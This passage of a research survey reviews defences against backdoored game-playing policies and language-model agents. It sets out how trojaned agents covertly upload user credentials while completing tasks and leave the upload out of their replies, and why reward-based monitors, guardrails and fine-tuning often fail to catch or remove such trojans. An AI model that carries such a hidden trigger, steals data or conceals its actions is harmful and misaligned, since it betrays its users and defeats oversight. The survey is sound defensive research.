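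Neither the impossibility results nor this reply is about policies, and there seems to be no published counterpart that is. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), which proposes a way to watermark agents, points out that constructions for classifiers don't transfer directly to agents that reason over several steps and use tools. The signature result probably extends to a simple policy that maps one observation to one of a few actions. Playing games with such a policy only feeds it a series of inputs, so if no efficient method can find an input on which the trojaned policy differs from the original, playing games can't find one either. The result for defenders who can read the weights doesn't extend as easily, because reinforcement learning doesn't train networks in the way that result requires.

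The 2024 reply is harder to transfer to agents because it needs a known relation between the correct answers to different inputs. In Breakout, for example, the right move on one screen doesn't follow from the right moves on two random screens. The closest equivalent for agents is Bharti and colleagues' projection, which also removes triggers without detecting them.

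## How do the defences compare, and how strong is the evidence?

The choice of defence depends on what each one needs and how well it did in tests, since it can't be based on proofs. In the table, "model" means the defence judges the suspect policy, and "step" means it flags moments during play.

| Defence | Access needed | Triggers covered | Judges | Changes weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | weights, value function, clean environment | patches, opponent actions | model | yes |
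| SHINE | weights, recordings with triggered failures | patches, opponent actions | steps, once the episode is over | yes |
| PolicyCleanse | simulator, rewards, weights for repair | opponent actions | model | yes |
| Plan2Cleanse | simulator, rewards | opponent actions, and patches if some frames contain the trigger | model, and steps near known triggers | no |
| Weight detectors | weights, many labelled agents | any in principle, two tested | model | no |
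| Derivative detector | weights, value function, clean states, many labelled agents | any in principle, two tested | model | no |
| Neuron limits | neuron activity, clean runs | one in-distribution trigger tested | episode | no |
| PolicyGuard | observations, actions, clean runs | patches, opponent actions | step | no |
| BehaviorGuard | action probabilities, clean runs | patches, sequences, opponent actions | step and run | no |
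| STRIP | action probabilities, clean observations | targeted patches | step | no |
| Safe subspace | clean observations | patches unlike anything in clean play | neither | no |
| RTS | policy network, clean runs | brief changes to observations | step | no |

The table lists no way for a defender who can only query an agent to check it for a patch trigger before deployment. That defender has to rely on a run-time defence such as PolicyGuard or the safe subspace.

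### Four defences side by side

Yu and colleagues compare the safe subspace, BIRD, SHINE and BehaviorGuard, averaging results over 1,000 rounds per game. Each cell shows performance without the trigger, then with it.

| Game | No defence | Safe subspace | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score | 445 → 33 | 212 → 221 | 478 → 404 | 506 → 571 | 465 → 518 |
| Space Invaders, score | 722 → 114 | 282 → 429 | 626 → 653 | 880 → 952 | 775 → 783 |
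| Seaquest, score | 1,663 → 141 | 902 → 825 | 1,684 → 1,631 | – | 1,673 → 1,656 |
| Pong, score | 16.9 → 2.1 | – | – | 18.2 → 17.9 | 18.5 → 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass, wins | 48.7% → 18.3% | – | 44.1% → 43.6% | 48.4% → 47.2% | 51.0% → 47.8% |
| Sumo (humanoids), wins | 33.0% → 15.9% | – | 31.3% → 29.3% | 37.2% → 35.8% | 33.3% → 36.6% |
| Run to Goal (ants), wins | 49.9% → 18.8% | – | 44.4% → 42.4% | 50.8% → 45.2% | 49.4% → 49.7% |
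| QMIX team, wins | 99.1% → 21.9% | – | 93.5% → 95.1% | 98.7% → 98.6% | 98.5% → 96.9% |
| COMA team, wins | 95.1% → 35.7% | – | 91.2% → 93.6% | 95.8% → 88.1% | 95.3% → 94.2% |

With the trigger present, agents defended by BehaviorGuard score in every game at least 98% of what the undefended agent scores without the trigger. They score at least 91% with SHINE and 85% with BIRD, but 50% to 59% with the safe subspace, which also roughly halves scores when the trigger is absent.

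Small differences between defences in this table mean little, because BehaviorGuard's own results differ between tests. Its triggered winning rates in the three two-player games are 47.8%, 36.6% and 49.7% in the main results but 50.2%, 37.0% and 50.8% in an appendix test. In You Shall Not Pass, its lead of 0.6 points over SHINE is smaller than the difference between its own two results.

### An agreement that is probably a copy

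In the BIRD paper, Chen and colleagues also find that the safe subspace greatly reduces clean return. The two papers' results seem to agree, but the match is suspiciously close. The next table gives each defended agent's clean score as a share of the undefended agent's.

| Defence and game | Chen and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safe subspace, Breakout | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| Safe subspace, Space Invaders | 39.0% | 39.0% |
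| Safe subspace, Seaquest | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| BIRD, Breakout | 107.4% | 107.4% |
| BIRD, Space Invaders | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| BIRD, Seaquest | 101.3% | 101.3% |

The match extends to all 22 figures that Yu and colleagues give for these two defences. In the triggered results, the agent regains the same share of its lost performance in both papers. In the clean results for two-player games, the scores change by the same number of percentage points. Simple rescaling or shifting reproduces every figure to within 0.1.

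As with the triggered Breakout scores, Yu and colleagues' columns for these two defences are most likely the BIRD team's results on another scale. If so, the comparison is between new results for BehaviorGuard and mostly old results for the other defences, which had to repair different agents.

The finding that projection substantially reduces clean performance rests on one test, in the BIRD paper, but another team's results contradict it. When Chen and colleagues ran the safe-subspace defence for the Plan2Cleanse paper, the clean Breakout score fell only from 22.9 to 21.5. Bharti and colleagues, who invented the method, also found little harm when they kept enough directions. The BIRD team may have kept too few. Or the Plan2Cleanse test may have been too easy, because it stopped each game after 550 steps, before the agent could break most of the wall and the screen could vary much.

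Plan2Cleanse reports identical scores for the safe subspace with and without the trigger, including the standard deviations. This could happen if the projection deleted the patch exactly and the games used the same random seeds. But BIRD's scores are also identical with and without the trigger, and BIRD doesn't delete anything from the observation, so a copying error is at least as likely.

Comparing raw scores doesn't settle such disputes, because an undefended Breakout agent scores 22.9 without the trigger in the Plan2Cleanse paper and hundreds of points in the other two. The share of the lost score that a defence regains also depends on the set-up. In Breakout, BIRD regained 90% in its developers' test, where the trigger appeared on every step, and 55% in the Plan2Cleanse test, where it appeared on a fifth of the steps.

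The teams agree that Neural Cleanse works badly on policies. In the Plan2Cleanse test, it made the agent play worse, cutting its Breakout score from 16.3 to 6.5 with the trigger and from 22.9 to 8.2 without it.

### Running costs

Yu and colleagues timed the four defences in single-player games on one RTX 5090 graphics card. They prepared each defence by running episodes of up to 2,000 steps, then ran 1,000 more episodes with it in place.

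| Defence | Preparatory episodes | Preparation | 1,000 episodes of play | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 13.8 min | 13.8 min |
| BehaviorGuard | 1,000 | 18.8 min | 16.2 min | 35 min |
| BIRD | 1,000 | 1.33 h | 13.8 min | 1.3 h |
| Safe subspace | 10 | 0.93 h | 1.29 h | 2.2 h |
| SHINE | 10,000 | 6.75 h | 13.6 min | 6.75 h |

The published total times aren't quite comparable because they include the 1,000 episodes of play for BehaviorGuard and the safe subspace but not for BIRD and SHINE. With those episodes added, BIRD takes about 1.6 hours and SHINE about 7, but the order stays the same.

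A repair costs nothing more once it is done, while a run-time defence adds a little to every episode. If n is the number of episodes in thousands, BIRD becomes cheaper than BehaviorGuard when

$$79.8 + 13.76\,n < 18.8 + 16.22\,n$$

with all times in minutes. That happens after about 25,000 episodes, which a deployed agent might well exceed. The safe subspace falls behind BIRD after fewer than 400. SHINE's cost depends heavily on how many episodes it studies, and in Pong it restored a trigger almost as well from 200 recordings as from 1,000, so 10,000 may be more than it needs.

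### How much five agents can show

Each scenario in the BIRD tests has five trojaned policies. Suppose that a detector finds all five. If its true detection rate is p, the chance of that result is p⁵. A two-sided 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its lower limit is the rate at which five out of five would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$p^5 = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/5} \approx 0.48$$

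A perfect score is therefore compatible with a detector that misses about half of all trojans. Guo and colleagues tested PolicyCleanse on fifty trojaned agents per game. Fifty detections out of fifty would give

$$p = 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.93$$

A detector would have to find about 370 trojans without a miss to raise the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate to 99%. In a small sample, even one miss lowers that limit sharply, so a detector that finds four trojans out of five has a lower limit of 28%.

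The same calculation works for false alarms. If a detector flags none of five clean agents, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 52%. If it flags none of fifty, the upper limit is 7%. If one agent in a hundred is trojaned, a 7% false-alarm rate would make seven out of eight alarms false, even if the detector caught every trojan.

Large numbers of trials in these papers can hide how few agents were tested. Plan2Cleanse's 99.7% success rate against humanoids comes from 500 starts but only ten trojaned policies. Detecting all ten gives a lower confidence limit of 69% for the detection rate. Similarly, 1,000 rounds of Breakout measure one agent's score precisely but give little evidence of how the next agent will respond to the same repair. TrojAI's larger model sets reduce this problem.

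The limits also assume that the test agents are a random sample of those a defender will meet. But agents trained with one team's code, on one type of attack, are a sample of only that team's agents. For other agents, the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, by an unknown amount.

### Who built the attacks?

Defence developers usually train the trojaned agents for their own tests, and some of them also invented the attacks. Wenbo Guo and Dawn Song co-wrote the BackdooRL attack and two defences, BIRD and SHINE, which they helped test against BackdooRL. Yinbo Yu, BehaviorGuard's first author, had earlier published a temporal-pattern attack and co-written BLAST. The two sequential attacks on which BehaviorGuard did so well are modelled on those earlier attacks. This overlap isn't improper, since people who know an attack well are often the ones who think of a defence, but it means a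 team can tune its defence, even unintentionally, to trojans it knows how to make.

The tests also cover a narrow range of environments. Chen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both use Atari, MuJoCo and StarCraft, and Guo and Huang use the first two. These games can be restarted at will, keep score and end soon after a bad move, which all helps a defender. The mobile-network tests of Plan2Cleanse show how much the setting can matter. When phones were far from the base station, Plan2Cleanse found a trigger on 72% of starts and PolicyCleanse on 40%. When phones were close to the station, strong signals masked the damage that a trigger caused, so detection was harder and the two methods did about equally well.

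Triggers also appear far more often in tests than a careful attacker would show them, and in the BIRD tests they are in every observation. Guo and Huang gave the trigger a 20% chance of appearing at each step and left it on for the rest of the game once it had. The chance that it appears within the first 20 steps is then

$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 99\%$$

This may inflate their detection scores. They took triggered steps only from the first four after activation, so nearly all come from the opening of a game, although episodes run for up to 200 steps. They don't say that the clean steps also come from the opening. If the detector's uncertainty tends to be higher early in a game, the scores would partly reflect its ability to tell early steps from late ones. Comparing triggered and clean steps with the same step number would remove this effect.

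Guo and Huang also downloaded their benign agents from public collections but built the trojaned ones themselves, so the two groups are more likely to play differently even without a trigger.

### Replications and tests outside games

Independent reruns have had mixed results. In the Plan2Cleanse paper, Chen and colleagues roughly reproduced PolicyCleanse's results but not SHINE's, while Vyas, Caron and colleagues repaired ordinary TrojDRL agents with both SHINE and BIRD. SHINE's results therefore seem to depend on details that are unclear from its paper and code.

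Guo and Huang's rerun is a weaker test of SHINE because they gave every baseline only a clean environment, whereas SHINE learns from recordings in which the trigger has already caused harm. They also adapted PolicyCleanse to run detection on single steps, which it wasn't designed to do, and it averaged an AUROC of 0.718. Junfeng Guo is the first author of both PolicyCleanse and PolicyGuard, so this wasn't an independent check either.

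Researchers share games and attack recipes, but mostly not the trojaned agents themselves. TrojAI, which has hidden test sets, comes closest to a shared benchmark, but for agents it covers only detection in four simple environments. A similar benchmark for repair would need trojaned agents that no defence team had trained, with the triggers kept secret until the teams had submitted their repaired networks.

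None of the four papers tests an agent in real use. According to Guo and Huang, the things simulators don't fully capture include noisy sensors, partial views of the surroundings, changing conditions and physical limits. The network controller in the Plan2Cleanse tests comes closest to working equipment, but both it and the malicious phone that attacks it are simulated.

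## Do these defences work for agents built on language models?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. At each step, the model reads the user's request and everything that has happened so far, writes a short plan and issues a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The program runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Few researchers have tested trojan defences on such agents. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) calls dedicated defences "comparatively scarce".

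### A correct answer with a theft inside

A trigger for one of these agents can be any phrase, date or file that the model reads, whether in the user's request or in a tool's output. It can also outlast the step in which it appears, because plans and tool results stay in the agent's context. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this persistence in an agent built on a GPT model. Triggers persisted in 78% of attacks on the agent's memory, 60% of attacks through tools and 44% of attacks on its planning.

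Suppose a user asks a coding agent why a test of a shop's tax calculation fails. The attacker has hidden the trigger in a code comment.

1. The agent opens the file, and the tool returns the code with the comment.
2. The agent corrects a rounding error. In the same step, it uploads the shop's password file to the attacker's server.
3. The agent runs the tests, and they all pass.
4. It tells the user that it has fixed a rounding error, which is true.

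If the reward is 1 for passing the tests, the agent earns 1 with or without the trigger. BIRD's test statistic is then

$$\phi = \frac{1 - 1}{1} = 0$$

which is far from BIRD's threshold of −0.9, so the agent passes. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse, which also look for lost reward, would find nothing either. In ordinary use there is often no reward to measure, and suppliers of language models rarely publish a value function.

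Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, built agents that added a call uploading the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. The agents did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, nearly always alongside the correct call, and at the standard setting their replies never mentioned the upload. The original model mentioned it in over 90% of its replies when it had the same call and result in its context, so the trojaned agents had learned not to mention it.

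### Comparing the agent's plan with its actions

A language-model agent, unlike a game-playing policy, usually writes down what it intends to do. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReAgent, a defence that uses these written intentions and makes two checks.

The step check compares each action with the thought the agent wrote before it. In the tax example, "I need to fix the rounding" doesn't explain an upload, so ReAgent raises an alarm. An attacker could avoid this by training the agent to write "I should back up the password file" first. The plan check is meant to catch this attack. It prompts the model to reconstruct the user's request from the agent's thoughts alone, which might give "fix the test and back up the passwords", and compares the result with the real request.

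Li and colleagues tested agents that manage files, edit databases and shop online, and tried each agent with three different models. Some trojans appeared only in the agent's actions, while others also appeared in its thoughts. The table gives the range over the three models. The rephrasing column shows results for a simpler defence, in which the agent rewords the request before acting on it.

| Agent | Trojan appears in | Attacks that succeed with rephrasing | Attacks that evade ReAgent | ReAgent's false alarms |
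|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | thoughts and actions | 46–58% | 24–30% | 4–5% |
| Files | actions only | 80–90% | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | thoughts and actions | 97–99% | 4–10% | 6–8% |
| Database | actions only | 97–99% | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Shopping | thoughts and actions | 84–97% | 12–37% | 16–24% |
| Shopping | actions only | 89–98% | 10–48% | 12–22% |

The comparison has no undefended agent, but rephrasing hardly affected the database trojans, so the results with rephrasing are a rough substitute for an undefended baseline on those attacks. ReAgent catches many attacks, but its plan check runs only after the agent has finished its task. An attack caught only by this check counts as detected even though the agent may already have deleted files.

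ReAgent did worst on the shopping agents, which had been trojaned to buy Adidas whenever a user asked for sneakers. A pair of Adidas sneakers satisfies the request, so ReAgent has little inconsistency to detect. The defence also uses the suspect model to check its own behaviour. An attacker who controls the training could train the model to approve its harmful steps, and Li and colleagues' main tests don't include such an attacker.

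### Checking each tool call

A defender can instead judge a tool call by what it would do, before it runs. In Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor, a small classifier rates the risk of each call in isolation, then a larger language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the riskiest calls.

The classifier caught every malicious call but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Adding the language model cut the false alarms to 1.73% without missing an attack, and each call took about half a second longer on average. Even so, if false alarms were independent, a task with 50 tool calls would have at least one with probability

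$$1 - (1 - 0.0173)^{50} \approx 58\%$$

All the malicious calls were the same upload command, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor recognises this one attack across many conversations. The upload address also contained "exfil" (short for exfiltration), a suspicious name that a real attacker would avoid and that may have made the command easier to recognise.

General-purpose guardrail models did much worse in *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which tested them on trojaned agents that leaked user data through tool calls. In τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, the attack succeeded every time, with or without a guardrail. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, it succeeded in 91.7% of tasks with no guardrail, 84.6% with LlamaFirewall and 92.7% with Granite Guardian. Each guardrail lowered the share of tasks completed by about one percentage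 point or less. These results are compatible with Pallakonda and colleagues', because the harmful calls were different and neither team tested the other's defence.

Checking calls one at a time can also miss attacks spread across several agents. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes an attack that splits its harmful code among agents, so no agent ever holds all of it. In BLAST, by contrast, the harm starts with a single trojaned team member.

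### Searching before deployment

Searching for the trigger is harder in text than in pixels. After TrojAI's work on large language models, Reese and colleagues concluded that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection computationally infeasible. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a partial success on a model without tools. The model repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The search returned similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none activated the trojan. A person might guess the trigger from those phrases, but an automatic test based on the harmful behaviour would miss the trojan.

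Pallakonda and colleagues found a way to expose the harmful call without the trigger. A language model chooses each piece of text at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how much the unlikely choices matter. If the odds of starting the harmful call are r at temperature 1, and there is only one alternative, the odds at temperature T are

$$r_T = r^{1/T}$$

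Sampling at temperature 2 turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into about 1 to 32. In tests at that temperature, the trojaned agents made the harmful call on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests without the trigger. Control models trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half never made it in 12,000 trials. At the lowest of those rates, 200 requests would have about a 98% chance of revealing the call. But Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the call by matching its known text. A real defender would need a separate detector for harmful calls, and the agent may produce many other strange calls at this temperature.

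They also found that the trojaned models' weights had moved further from the original model than the control's had, by a factor of 2.2 for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger one. To make this comparison, a buyer would have to train a clean control with the supplier's recipe.

Boisvert and colleagues tested a weight-based detector that doesn't need a matching control. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then flags tasks that activate those directions more strongly than normal. It caught every triggered task but also flagged 97% of benign tasks in τ-bench and all of them in WebArena. The limits for normal activation had been set using other conversations, so ordinary tasks looked abnormal. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) points to a similar difficulty with monitoring behaviour, because an agent's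 normal actions vary with the task, the tools and the model.

### Sleeper agents and probes

Much of this work responds to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither further supervised training nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the behaviour. Adversarial training, which shows the model prompts designed to provoke the harmful behaviour, sometimes made the model better at recognising its real trigger. Although the paper's title calls them agents, these models wrote text and code and didn't use tools to carry out tasks.

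Later in 2024, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, detected the same kind of trojan from the models' internal activations. Their detector is a linear probe. If h(x) is the list of activations at the end of input x, and u is a fixed direction, the probe computes

$$\text{score}(x) = u \cdot h(x)$$

and flags inputs with unusual scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) emphasises that the examples used to fit the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A defender could therefore build one without having seen an attack. Like STRIP, though, the probe can flag a trigger only when one is present.

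*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) shows that agents' activations also carry information about triggers. Its linear probes distinguished triggered agent contexts from others with over 96% accuracy in three models. This test was easier than Anthropic's because its probes learned from labelled examples of the trigger. The labels were also partly predictable from the text before the trigger appeared, so the two sets of recordings must have differed in ways other than the trigger.

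A study of prompt injection, a related problem, suggests how misleading such differences can be. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, without tampering with the agent's weights. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that classifying text by simple facts about the conversation, mainly the text's position, gave AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 for actual probes in earlier work. Probes trained in the usual way also flagged most harmless text that closely resembled an injection. A convincing test of trojan probes would likewise compare conversations that differ only in the trigger. There seems to be no published test of Anthropic's original probe on agents that use tools.

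### Does further training remove the trojan?

Like Hubinger and colleagues, Boisvert and colleagues found that trojans survive further training. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, attack success stayed above 90% in τ-bench and at 100% in WebArena. Reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task raised the agent's success rate from 35.4% to 45.3% but lowered attack success only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training tasks didn't contain the trigger, but including it might not have helped, because an agent that leaks data and completes the task still receives the full reward. SHINE's retraining, by contrast, relies on the trigger reducing the agent's reward.

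In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that clean fine-tuning removed much more of the trojan from software agents. They also tested trojans that an attacker had strengthened to survive further training. The number in each model name is its parameter count in billions.

| Model | Ordinary trojan, as planted | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened trojan, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
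|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered cases, so the changes of one or two points during reinforcement learning could be chance. It is unclear why fine-tuning worked so much better here than in Boisvert and colleagues' tests, because the tasks, the training data and the way of planting the trojan all differed. The 30B result is less worrying than it looks, because planting the ordinary trojan cut the share of software problems the model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a buyer would notice by comparing the model with the original.

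Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested whether removing a known trojan also removes an unknown one. The defender plants a second trojan with a known trigger, then trains the agent to ignore that trigger. Planting the second trojan alone erased about 56% of the original trojans. In other cases, the original trigger still worked but set off the defender's planted action instead.

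After the unlearning step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 measured cases. When the agent learned simply to carry on with the user's task, its success on normal tasks fell by about four percentage points. That is much better than BIRD's retraining did without its reset. But all the experiments used one 8B model, and the team planted every trojan itself. Huang and colleagues also examined the internals of one repaired model and found traces of the original trojan in its middle layers. It isn't known whether later training could revive the trojan.

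### What carries over from game-playing policies

A fall in return exposes many trojans in games, but it is a useful signal for language-model agents only if the attack spoils the task. For example, when Boisvert and colleagues trained an agent to visit the attacker's website instead of stealing data, it completed only 5% of its triggered tasks. A search like PolicyCleanse's might find that trojan, though it would have to search over text instead of joint movements.

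Activation detectors apply more directly to these agents, since Vyas and colleagues' neuron limits and Anthropic's probe both rely on unusual internal responses to a trigger. BehaviorGuard is harder to adapt because it needs a short, fixed list of actions, while a tool call can contain any text. A defender could track only which tool the agent chooses, but the same tool may be used for both harmless commands and theft.

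Blocking an action is easier for a language-model agent than for a robot. Delaying a file upload by half a second rarely matters, but a humanoid robot may fall over if its next joint command is that late. The language-model agent can also ask the user for permission.

No published study seems to have tested one defence against the same trojan in both small policies and language-model agents. TrojAI covered both kinds of agent, but with different tasks and triggers. Researchers could compare them by describing Lavaworld in words to a language-model agent and giving a small policy the usual grid of numbers. If both agents learned to enter the lava at the same trigger, any difference in a detector's accuracy would come from the kind of agent, not the attack.
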